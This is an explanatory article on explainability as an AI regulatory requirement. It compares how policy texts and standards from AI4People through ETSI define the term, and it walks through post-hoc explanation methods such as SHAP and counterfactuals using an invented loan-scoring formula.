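# Explainability as a Regulatory Requirement for AI: Technical Explanation and Understanding of Purpose

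## Why AI systems are asked to explain themselves

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the capacity of a system, or of the people who run it, to give others an account of the system's outputs. Some European documents instead use the term "explicability", which is somewhat broader. International organisations, standards bodies and legislatures now call for explainability, often as a condition of trusting AI. Sometimes they call for a description of how a model got from its inputs to its output, and sometimes for an account of what the system is for, why an organisation chose to use it, and what reasons support a decision about a particular person.

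People expected reasons for decisions before there were computers, and they still expect a bank manager or benefits officer to explain a refusal. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces the worry about opaque systems to this habit of explaining and justifying decisions. On his account, the aim is for the humans who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they made with its help. Nobody, he argues, expects the system to give its own reasons, because that would require far more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to AI.

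Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure lets outsiders check whether a system complies with the law, find errors and bias in it, and challenge its decisions. They open with the case of a machine-learning tool that Amazon developed to screen CVs. When Amazon tested the tool, it found that it put women at a systematic disadvantage.

### A refused loan

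Take an invented lender that scores applicants for a consumer loan with this formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 60 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

The lender accepts anyone who scores 560 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros a year, has missed one payment, and has lived at her address for four years. Her income adds 60 points, the missed payment subtracts 60, and the four years add 20, bringing her score to 520. The lender refuses her because she is 40 points short.

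The formula has four fixed numbers (500, 2, 60 and 5), and anyone can follow it by hand. Real models may be far too complex to write out this way. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the largest language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, which are the same kind of number as the lender's 2 or 60. Credit models are usually much smaller, but even a few thousand interacting parameters are too many to follow by hand.

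### Written rules and learned models

A credit committee may have chosen the 2, the 60 and the 5. In that case the formula is a written rule, and the people who wrote it can explain, if they remember, why a missed payment takes away 60 points and not 40. Alternatively, a computer may have fitted the numbers to the records of past borrowers. Then the formula is a learned model, and the short explanation for the 60 is that it fitted the records best.

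The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, relies heavily on the distinction between AI and software that only follows human-written rules. *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Systems usually meet the definition by learning from data, but some that reason from knowledge encoded by experts also qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter to illustrate learning. People label emails as spam or not spam, and the system finds patterns that go with each label and applies them to unlabelled emails. A database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month does not learn patterns.

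Many of the models that are hard to explain are neural networks, and Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers train one. A network is a mathematical function made of many small units in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, transforms the sum, and passes the result along connections, each with a weight that sets how much gets through. The designers choose the layout and some starting weights, then feed in examples with known answers. For a lender, these would be past loans marked 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. A common one is the squared loss, (y − f(x))², where y is the true answer and f(x) is the network's prediction. If the network gives 0.3 for a borrower who defaulted, the loss is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. A learning algorithm repeatedly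 adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The designers then test the network on loans they had held back, and if it does badly, they change the settings and start over.

People choose the data, layout and measure of error for a network, but no one chooses the final weights, so the engineers who built it may be unable to say what any one weight does. Such a system is commonly called a "black box" because an observer can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Müller compares it to how behaviourists in psychology treat the human mind.

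The lender's formula may not be AI in the legal sense. Recital 12 excludes it if a committee wrote it. If a computer fitted it, its status is doubtful, because the Commission's guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, and a passage on established optimisation methods mentions linear and logistic regression, the standard techniques for fitting such a formula. The guidelines are not binding, and the boundary remains unclear. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reports that financial firms still find the definition of an AI system hard to apply to the models they already run. The formula is best treated as a readable stand-in for larger models that clearly count as AI.

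### Three sources of opacity

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person and the time. Müller adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. The same score can therefore be opaque to the applicant but clear to the lender's analysts, and the reason she cannot understand it matters.

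The simplest reason is secrecy, as when a lender has a formula and will not show it. Müller calls this "shallow opacity" and gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that the system has decided, though the bank could find out the reasons. Organisations usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets and the fear that people will "game" the system. New York City officials have used both arguments to justify keeping details of the city's school admissions lottery from parents.

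Cofone and Strandburg accept that either concern can be real but think organisations invoke both far too freely. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure; the disclosure concerns things people can change; changing them is worthwhile; and the change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it. The loan formula shows how much these conditions exclude. An applicant who learns how many points a missed payment loses her and starts paying on time raises her score by becoming a better borrower, which is not gaming. Years at an address is a weaker stand-in for reliability. Somebody who moves every year could keep a parent's address on paper and gain five points a year without becoming more reliable.

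Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. Suppose the lender publishes everything, but the model is a regression with two hundred variables. A statistician could work through it and most applicants could not. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on work by Jenna Burrell to make the point that opacity can belong to the user as well as to the system. The remedy is to find someone who can read the model, and governments and judges already call on experts for this sort of thing, as *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) notes in setting out a similar scheme by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. (Chesterman's label for this kind is "complexity opacity", which invites confusion; he reserves "natural opacity" for systems that are opaque by their very design.)

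Complexity can also make a system opaque to experts. A specialist may understand every operation in a network and still be unable to trace millions of them. Sometimes the problem seems to go beyond the number of operations. *Brokerage in the Black Box* points out that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it produced a given output. Stein and Raidl add that both the patterns a finished network encodes and the process by which it learned them can be opaque. They attribute the opacity of the learning process to features of training itself. The result can depend heavily on the starting weights and the particular training data, and each adjustment affects the next. Removing those features would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. However, their argument concerns the learning process, and it does not follow that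 nobody can ever explain an individual credit decision.

Cofone and Strandburg dispute how much this last kind of opacity excuses. A lender that uses an inscrutable model chose to use it, often when a simpler one would have performed nearly as well, and the lender can still disclose what it set the model to predict and what data went into the training. This argument seems right but incomplete. It also means that a single legal duty is unlikely to address every kind of opacity, because an order to disclose ends secrecy but does not help an applicant or expert who cannot understand the disclosure.

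### Who has to explain, and under what kind of rule

A decision like this one involves several parties. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act's definitions, including importers and distributors, but two matter most for explanation. Under *Article 3*, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the lender bought its scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built the model for its own use is both. The applicant is an affected person, a term Article 3 uses but does not define. Cofone and Strandburg call people in her position "decision-subjects".

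The split matters because the parties know different things. A software company knows how it trained the model but may not know why a particular lender set the cutoff at 560. The lender knows why but may never have seen the training data. The applicant may know neither, but she is the one who knows whether she missed the payment.

What those who build and run AI must do depends on the kind of text that applies to them. A voluntary principle sets out how people ought to behave and carries no penalty. A typical example comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says that those who build and run AI "should" provide information on the factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". A lender would not break any law merely by ignoring it.

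A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a standards body, of how to build, test or document something. Firms can generally choose whether to follow one, unless a law or contract requires it. Standards are attractive because they turn a broad duty into steps an engineer can carry out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes standards as giving providers technical solutions for complying with the Act, and attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to their late arrival.

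Binding law creates duties that authorities and courts can enforce. One such law, the AI Act, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", its category for uses that need stricter rules. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines apply this category to consumer credit-scoring models, whether the lender runs its own or gets one from a third party. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

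### What "explain this refusal" can mean

If the applicant asks the lender to explain the refusal, she might want to know how it arrived at 520. The answer is 500 plus 60, minus 60, plus 20. For a large network, the answer would require special methods of explanation, but the question would still be how the model turned her inputs into that output. We can call this the technical reading of a demand for explainability.

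She might instead want to know why the lender uses a score like this at all, which the arithmetic does not explain. On this purpose-level reading, an answer would say what the lender wants the score to do, such as predict who will repay or speed up applications, who decided to rely on it, why it uses addresses, and why the cutoff is 560. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI draw a related distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal to it, and its intended purpose, which includes the setting in which people are to use it. A credit model's objective might be to predict defaults with as little error as possible, while its intended purpose might be to help a lender decide on small consumer loans.

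Or she might be asking what entitles the lender to turn her down. She would then be asking for a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision is right, or at least permitted, under the rules that apply to it, regardless of the process that produced it. Müller uses a similar example, a rejected credit card application, and writes that people who ask "why?" want a justification in terms of reasons as well as an explanation in terms of causes.

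A complete answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. If the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer with the same name, the lender can show that it calculated the score correctly and uses it for a sensible purpose, but she should still have scored 580 points and received the loan.

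## How policy documents define explicability and explainability

Policy documents rarely distinguish between the applicant's three questions. Between 2018 and 2025, academics, expert groups, intergovernmental bodies and standards organisations defined explicability or explainability in texts that are not laws, often borrowing from one another. The definitions differ on what someone has to explain, who should receive the explanation, and when less than a full explanation is acceptable.

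### A fifth principle for AI ethics

European AI policy uses the word "explicability" in large part because of *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls, Beltrametti and colleagues, 2018). *AI4People* compares 47 principles from six existing sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a list from a House of Lords committee, with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice.

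The four bioethics principles covered most of what the six sets contained. However, all six sets also called for understanding how AI systems reach decisions and holding someone to account for them, which did not fit readily under any of the four. This demand appeared as "transparency" in the Asilomar list, "intelligibility" for the Lords committee and "accountability" for the European Commission's ethics advisers. Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle and called it explicability.

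They define it by two questions. Intelligibility answers "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" The question about how a system works fits the technical reading. The question about responsibility asks for a person or organisation, which is less than asking for a reason. Our lender could show how its formula produces 520 and name the manager who answers for the formula, and it would have met both halves of the definition without telling the applicant what the score is for or why her address matters. (She could presumably go on to ask the manager, which may be the point of knowing who is responsible.)

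Floridi and colleagues go further than their definition of explicability when they argue that the other four principles depend on it. People cannot tell whether AI is beneficial unless they understand the good or harm it is doing to society, and they cannot sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. To hold anyone responsible for a bad outcome, they need some understanding of why it happened. Explaining how a model works would not provide all of this understanding. A regulator who could trace every weight in a credit model would still need figures on refusals and defaults to know whether the model was benefiting borrowers.

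*AI4People* intends explanations for the person "on the street". It recommends that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially when something has gone wrong. It limits this to systems that make socially significant decisions and expects different industries to need their own frameworks. For court cases in which disclosure would be too dangerous, it suggests technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Its recommendation on explicability contains no exception for models that nobody can explain.

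Other writers use "explicability" more broadly. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes it as an "umbrella term" and cites Ursin and colleagues, who divide it into four levels: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Those levels omit accountability, which is half of the original definition.

### The European expert group's draft

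The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation on 18 December 2018. The group adopted all five principles from *AI4People* but described explicability slightly differently. In a footnote, it credits Floridi and colleagues with using "explicability" to cover intelligibility and explainability, whereas they had written intelligibility and accountability. The footnote also mentions accountability, so the error is minor, but it shows how quickly the term's meaning began to change.

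Under the principle of explicability, the group distinguishes two kinds of transparency and holds that both matter ethically. "Technological transparency" means that people with different levels of expertise can audit and understand a system. "Business model transparency" means that people know the intentions of the system's developers and deployers. Although "business model" usually refers to a way of making money, this definition is an early and clear statement of the purpose-level reading. With both kinds of transparency, the applicant could see how the lender reached her score of 520 and what it wanted from the score, which might be to reduce defaults or staff.

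The draft's definition of explainability narrows as the draft moves from principles to practice. Chapter II turns the five principles into ten requirements. Under "Transparency", the group defines explainability as the capability to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which systems make decisions and adapt, along with the origin and handling of their data. The definition no longer mentions developers' intentions, though the nearby text still calls for openness about choices of data sources and development processes.

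The group was also ambivalent about "how" and "why". In a passage on traceability, meaning the documentation of decisions and the process behind them, it concedes that a record can show how a decision came about but cannot always show why. A page later it writes that a trustworthy system is one where people can understand why it behaves as it does, and admits that this is still an open challenge for neural networks. Together, the passages make trust depend on an understanding that the group did not think engineers could yet provide for an important class of systems.

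The assessment list at the end, a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves, also covers purpose. Under transparency, the questions headed "Purpose" cover who may benefit from the product, whether its makers have communicated its usage scenarios and limitations, and the criteria for deploying it. The questions on traceability cover the reasons or criteria behind outcomes and the decisions the system would have made in different cases.

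In the draft, the word "purpose" appears most often in the phrase "ethical purpose", which the group uses to mean compliance with fundamental rights, regulation and core values. A credit model could have an ethical purpose in this sense even if its actual purpose remained undisclosed.

### The final guidelines and their fallback

The consultation drew more than 500 comments. The final text is dated 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). In it, the group reduced the ten requirements to seven.

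The principle of explicability now has three parts. Processes need to be transparent, organisations should openly communicate the capabilities and purpose of their systems, and decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group's draft had applied the same qualifier to tracing individual decisions back to their inputs.

The requirement is easier to check when it concerns the system's purpose rather than its developers' intentions. Intentions can be private, and people on the same project may have different ones. If a lender publishes the purpose of its credit score, outsiders can compare that purpose with how the lender uses the score. They could see a mismatch, for example, if the lender said the score was for small consumer loans and then used it to set rents.

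The phrase "to the extent possible" is also sensibly placed, because it qualifies the explanation of decisions but not the communication of purpose. A lender may be unable to trace how a large network reached a score, but it can't reasonably claim that its own reasons for buying the network are too complex to explain.

The group's detailed requirement on transparency closed the gap it had left in December. There, explainability covers both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as where to apply the system. The group adds that explanations should be available for the system's design choices, the extent to which it shapes the organisation's decision-making, and the rationale for deploying it. It still calls this "business model transparency". This is the fullest definition in this section that applies both readings to the single word "explainability".

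The group then deals with black boxes. It accepts that nobody can always explain why a model generated a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. In those cases it allows other measures to stand in, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights:

- **Traceability.** The lender keeps records of the past loans it used for training, how it labelled them, and which version of the model scored the applicant.
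- **Auditability.** Internal or external auditors can examine the data, the algorithm and the design process, and could check, for example, whether the model makes more errors for one group of borrowers than for another.
- **Communication.** The lender tells people what the system can do and where it tends to fail.

These measures are worth having: they protect applicants in general, and an audit may catch problems that no single applicant could notice. But an applicant could receive all of them and still not know why she scored 520, because they do not include an explanation of her case.

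The guidelines also create an awkward incentive. Under them, a lender is expected to explain each refusal if its formula is readable, but can fall back on records and audits if it uses an unreadable network. Since the lender picks the model, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, it has some control over which of these it must provide. The group's condition about fundamental rights limits the problem without removing it. So does its view that the need for explicability depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, because the group sets no threshold and a lender would have to judge for itself how serious a refused loan is.

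The assessment list outlasted the draft's other mechanisms. According to the European Commission, more than 350 stakeholders helped pilot a prototype, which then became a revised tool for developers and deployers.

### The OECD and the affected person's understanding

Ministers from OECD countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) about six weeks after the expert group finished. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, those who build and run AI should provide "meaningful information" so that people can understand AI systems in general, know when they are dealing with AI, and understand and challenge particular outputs.

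The qualification "where feasible and useful" applies only to the third of these ends, the plain-language information on data, factors, processes or logic that helps people understand an output. The separate item on information for challenging an output has no such qualification. The whole principle carries a looser condition, that information should suit the context and the state of the art. On this wording, a lender that could not feasibly explain its model's logic would still owe a refused applicant information on which to base a challenge.

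The OECD's current text dates from May 2024, when it was revised partly to clarify what information AI actors should provide. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) summarises the change as requiring plain information on factors and logic so that people can challenge outcomes, rather than understand them. The OECD's text instead gives understanding as the purpose of that information.

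In its commentary, the OECD defines explainability as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. A complete and accurate description of a model would not meet this definition if those people could not follow it. This helps to explain why the OECD does not generally ask for source code or datasets, which it notes may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may also be trade secrets.

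According to the commentary, an organisation can explain an outcome by giving the main or determinant factors, by giving the data or logic behind it, or by explaining why a similar-looking case came out differently. For example, it could compare the refused applicant with a neighbour who has the same income and the same four years at his address but no missed payments, and who scores 580 and gets the loan. She can then learn what made the difference without seeing the formula.

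The OECD warns that explainability may make some systems less accurate, because designers may have to cut the variables to a number small enough for people to understand. It says that explainability may also affect privacy and security, and that the added expense may burden small firms most.

Under Principle 1.3, people should learn a system's capabilities and limitations. The commentary also refers to understanding how a system is developed, trained and deployed, so that consumers can make better choices. This is the technical sense of explainability, adapted for lay people, and the principle does not cover why an organisation chose to use the system. The right to challenge an output comes closer to requiring justification, because a person who contests a refusal will usually want to argue that it was wrong.

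### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted by acclamation in November 2021, defines explainability as making the outcomes of AI systems intelligible. The definition also covers the input, output and functioning of "each algorithmic building block" and how each block contributes to the outcome.

Taken literally, UNESCO's definition is the most demanding technical definition of the period. The lender's formula would meet it, since its building blocks are a starting value and three terms that anyone can add up. For a neural network, it is unclear whether the building blocks are layers, single units or something larger, and the difficulty of meeting the definition depends on which is meant. UNESCO softens the demand by adding that outcomes and the steps leading to them should "aim" to be understandable, in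 a way appropriate to the context.

UNESCO calls for a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effect on the end user is more than temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A refused consumer loan is hard to classify under this test, because the applicant can try another lender but may find that it uses much the same score. UNESCO also says that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to staff who can correct it. This second requirement sounds much more like a demand for justification than for a description of the system's building blocks.

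UNESCO also covers the purpose-level reading, but under its principle of proportionality, which calls for organisations to justify both the choice to use AI and the choice of a particular method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. Our lender would have to justify using an automated score at all, not just state its purpose. UNESCO does not call this justification explainability, and it does not specify that the applicant should receive it.

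UNESCO goes further than the OECD on source code, accepting that transparency may require organisations to share code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights.

### NIST's separation of what, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Eversheds Sutherland's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance* describes the framework as voluntary. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), distinguishes transparency, which can answer "what happened" in the system, from explainability, which can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability, which can answer "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

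In the loan example, transparency would mean disclosing that an automated model scored the application at 520 and that the lender refused anyone below 560. Explainability would mean showing how the model calculated the score. Interpretability would mean telling the applicant what that score means, perhaps that the lender considers the risk of default too high for an unsecured loan.

NIST's formal definitions draw a similar distinction. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation, while interpretability is the meaning of their output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". This use of "interpretability" can mislead engineers, because in machine learning the word usually describes a model simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as the lender's formula. A lender could use such a model without telling the applicant what her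 score means, or give a good account of what the scores mean even though the model is opaque.

The meaning of "why" is less settled than this scheme suggests. NIST proposes to address poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. "Because of the missed payment" seems to answer that question, but it describes mechanism as much as meaning. NIST refers readers to its separate report on the psychology of explainability and interpretability, which discusses the difference at length.

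NIST puts much of the purpose-level reading under transparency, which includes design decisions, intended use cases, and how and when deployment decisions were made "and by whom". A legislator who borrowed only NIST's definition of explainability would therefore cover how a system works but not its purpose.

NIST also has a different audience in mind from the OECD. It presents explainability and interpretability mainly as help for those who operate, oversee or use a system, and the applicant does none of these in the usual sense. Its account of transparency covers a slightly wider group, including anyone who interacts with a system, knowingly or not.

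NIST's framework sets no minimum for explainability. It says organisations should tailor descriptions to the recipient's role and knowledge, and may have to trade interpretability against accuracy or privacy. It gives no rule for making these trade-offs, but advises organisations to resolve them openly and with appropriate justification. The framework is being revised.

### ISO/IEC and ETSI

ISO/IEC 22989, a joint AI vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines a system as explainable if it can present the "important factors" behind its results in terms that people can understand. A lender could meet this definition by providing a short list of factors. The definition does not mention the system's purpose or specify who must understand the explanation.

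It also does not define "important", which matters even for a simple formula. The applicant would have reached 580 without the missed payment, or exactly 560 with an income of 50,000 euros. Either her payment record or her income could therefore count as the important factor.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), the European standards organisation ETSI quotes this definition and adds its own, which describes explicability as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood". ETSI treats "explicability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, remarking that the latter is not a commonly accepted word in UK English. However, the two definitions are not really equivalent, because accounting for an action can include its purpose and the person responsible for it. ETSI's detailed requirements include both.

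Those requirements start with what ETSI calls static explicability, which is documentation of the system that a layperson should be able to read. It must state the system's purpose and the part AI plays in it, where the data comes from, what each data source is for, and who is liable for correcting errors. ETSI's example is a garden camera that learns from labelled pictures to record which animals cross the lawn at night. The owner can understand what the camera is for and where its training data came from, and can test it by walking a dog past.

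For the lender, this would mean stating why it collects applicants' address histories and how it uses them. It would also mean identifying who has to correct an applicant's file when it contains someone else's payment record. An applicant with such an error might find that name more useful than an explanation of the calculation.

ETSI links purpose directly to trust, as the European expert group had done, and says that nobody should trust a system whose purpose is unclear. It also expects the documentation to reveal bad purposes. If someone builds a recruitment tool to filter candidates by a personal characteristic, for example, the documentation should show this. ETSI leaves it to others to decide whether the filter is lawful.

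The second half of the specification covers run-time explicability, a service that gathers evidence about a system's actions while it runs. Recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system, so ETSI asks designers to specify which events the system logs. Each record must identify what triggered the event and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved.

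Designers must also publish how accurate they expect the system to be, and ETSI recommends measuring this by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds. If a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats, and the system labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly, its precision is 5/8 (62.5%) and its recall is 5/12 (about 42%). These figures help people decide how far to rely on a system, but they do not explain any single output in either sense of explainability.

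The ETSI standard only briefly covers methods for explaining the individual outputs of complex models, as a complement to the rest. It puts purpose, data and liability first, whereas the ISO/IEC standard defines explainability only in terms of the factors behind a result. A firm that tells a customer its system is "explainable" could mean it in either sense.

### The definitions compared

The classification below depends partly on which sections of a document one reads. UNESCO and NIST define explainability in technical terms but ask for purpose-level information under other headings, so the table lists their documents as containing both readings.

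| Text | What someone should explain | To whom | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI4People*, 2018 | How the system works and who is responsible for it | Individuals and the general public | Technical, with accountability |
| High-Level Expert Group draft, 2018 | Mechanisms and data; the intentions of developers and implementers | People with varying expertise | Both, but "explainability" itself is technical |
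| High-Level Expert Group final text, 2019 | Technical processes, related human decisions and the rationale for deployment | People affected directly or indirectly | Both, within "explainability" |
| OECD Principle 1.3, 2019, revised 2024 | Data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, where feasible and useful | People affected by the output | Technical, in lay terms |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Outcomes and algorithmic building blocks; separately, the choice to use AI | End users and people whose rights are affected | Both, with purpose under proportionality |
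| NIST framework, 2023 | Mechanisms; separately, the meaning of outputs and decisions about deployment | Mainly operators, overseers and users | Both, with purpose under interpretability and transparency |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors influencing results | Humans, unspecified | Technical |
| ETSI specification, 2025 | System purpose, data and liable party; evidence about actions at run time | Laypeople, developers and others in the supply chain | Both, with purpose mandatory |

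## The technical reading: explaining how the model reached its output

In one form or another, all the policy documents above call for an explanation of how a system turns its inputs into an output. On the technical reading, nothing more is required, so the lender has explained the refusal once it has shown how the model got from an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and four years at the same address to a score of 520.

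The best argument for this reading is that nobody can check any other account of the decision without knowing what the model did with the data. Suppose the lender cites the missed payment as its reason for refusing. The lender may be sincere, but if the model gave the missed payment almost no weight and marked the applicant down for her short time at her address, the stated reason had little to do with the refusal. A statement of purpose has the same weakness. The lender might believe that years at an address measure stability, while the model uses them as a rough stand-in for age.

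People can check some claims about a model from its outputs alone. Amazon learned that its CV-screening tool put women at a disadvantage by testing the tool, without reading its weights. But an applicant who wants to know what counted against her can't learn it from a comparison of rejection rates between groups.

The argument works only if the technical account is faithful, meaning it matches what the model does. A faithful account of an unfair model shows the unfairness.

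### Readable models and post-hoc methods

One way to get a faithful account is to use a model that people can read. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists the types that researchers usually accept as readable: linear models such as the loan formula, decision trees (branching series of questions), and lists or sets of if-then rules. These models need no separate explanation, at least while they are small.

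The alternative is to use any model and explain it afterwards with a separate method. Such an explanation is called post-hoc. It can be global, describing how the model behaves across all applicants, or local, describing one decision.

A common global method is the partial dependence plot, or PDP. The analyst sets every past applicant's income to 20,000 euros and averages the model's scores, repeats this at 21,000 euros and so on, then plots the averages against income. For the loan formula, the plot is a straight line that rises 2 points per thousand euros. Another global method is to train a small decision tree to imitate the complex model. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. A tree that matches the model on 95 of 100 applications has a fidelity of 0.95 and explains the other five incorrectly.

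The applicant needs a local explanation, and most of the technical and legal argument concerns these.

### Shapley values

The best-known local method is SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, or features, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. Methods that divide a score among features in this way are called feature attribution methods.

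Suppose that past applicants averaged 40,000 euros in income, 0.5 missed payments and six years at their address. The average score is then 500 + 80 − 30 + 30 = 580, and the applicant is 60 points below it. If we replace the averages with her own values one at a time, her income lowers the score from 580 to 560, the missed payment lowers it to 530, and her time at the address lowers it to 520.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
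|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 40 | 2 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 5 | −10 |

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) gives the general rule that, in a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The order in which the inputs are replaced makes no difference.

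With other models the order does matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the usual formula for the contribution of input j:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The value v(J) is the average score when the inputs in J take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other people. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before j.

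For example, suppose a learned model behaves like the formula but takes off an extra 40 points when someone has missed a payment and has also lived at their address for under five years. Suppose also that half of all applicants have missed one payment and the rest none, that half have moved within five years, and that the two facts are unrelated. A quarter of applicants then lose the 40 points, so the average loss is 10. This applicant's expected loss rises to 20 once we know she missed a payment, and to 40 once we also know she moved within five years. The figures are the same if we learn about her address first, so the first fact always adds 10 points to the expected loss and the second adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, each fact adds 15. The final contributions are −20 for income, −45 for the missed payment and −25 for the address, which take her from the new average of 570 to 480.

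The equal split follows from Shapley's rules for fair division, and nothing in the model assigns half of the deduction to the address.

Even the simple figures are easy to misread. In the original formula, the missed payment contributes −30, but the applicant would have scored 60 points more without it. The SHAP figure is only half of that difference because the method compares her with an average applicant who has half a missed payment. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared her with applicants in a richer city, where the average income was 50,000 euros and nothing else differed, income would contribute −40 and replace the missed payment as the main factor, although her score and the formula would stay the same.

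### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. The refused applicant would have been accepted with a clean payment record (580 points), an income of 50,000 euros (560), twelve years at her address, or both an income of 40,000 euros and eight years at her address.

Günther and colleagues define the strict version as the closest case with a different outcome, so someone has to decide what "close" means. If one payment, one year and one thousand euros each count as a single step, removing the missed payment is the smallest of the three single changes. The lender could instead measure each change against how much applicants typically differ. If they typically differ by 20,000 euros in income and half a payment in missed payments, raising the income is a change of one typical difference and removing the missed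 payment is a change of two, so raising the income is the smaller change.

Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can test them. The lender enters the altered application and checks whether the output is an approval. This works even if nobody can follow the model's internal steps.

Anchors, another local method, give a rule that the applicant meets and that nearly always leads to the same decision. Under the loan formula, one such rule is that anyone with at least one missed payment, an income of no more than 40,000 euros and less than eight years at their address is refused. This rule has no exceptions, so its precision is 1. Its coverage is the share of applicants who meet it.

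### Why the figures become approximations

The loan formula makes all these methods look better than they are. With three inputs there are only eight sets to consider, but a model with twenty inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A popular version of SHAP called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the contributions. As *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes, KernelSHAP tries out groups of inputs, fills in the missing ones from a background set of other people's data, and fits the contributions to the results by weighted least squares. Mixing people's data like this can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same employer. The model still scores them, and those scores are used in the explanation.

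LIME, an older method, is more explicitly an approximation. It generates many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each one through the model to get a score, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to these weighted scores, usually with only a few inputs, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Applied to the loan formula, LIME should recover the 2, the −60 and the 5, because that model is already linear.

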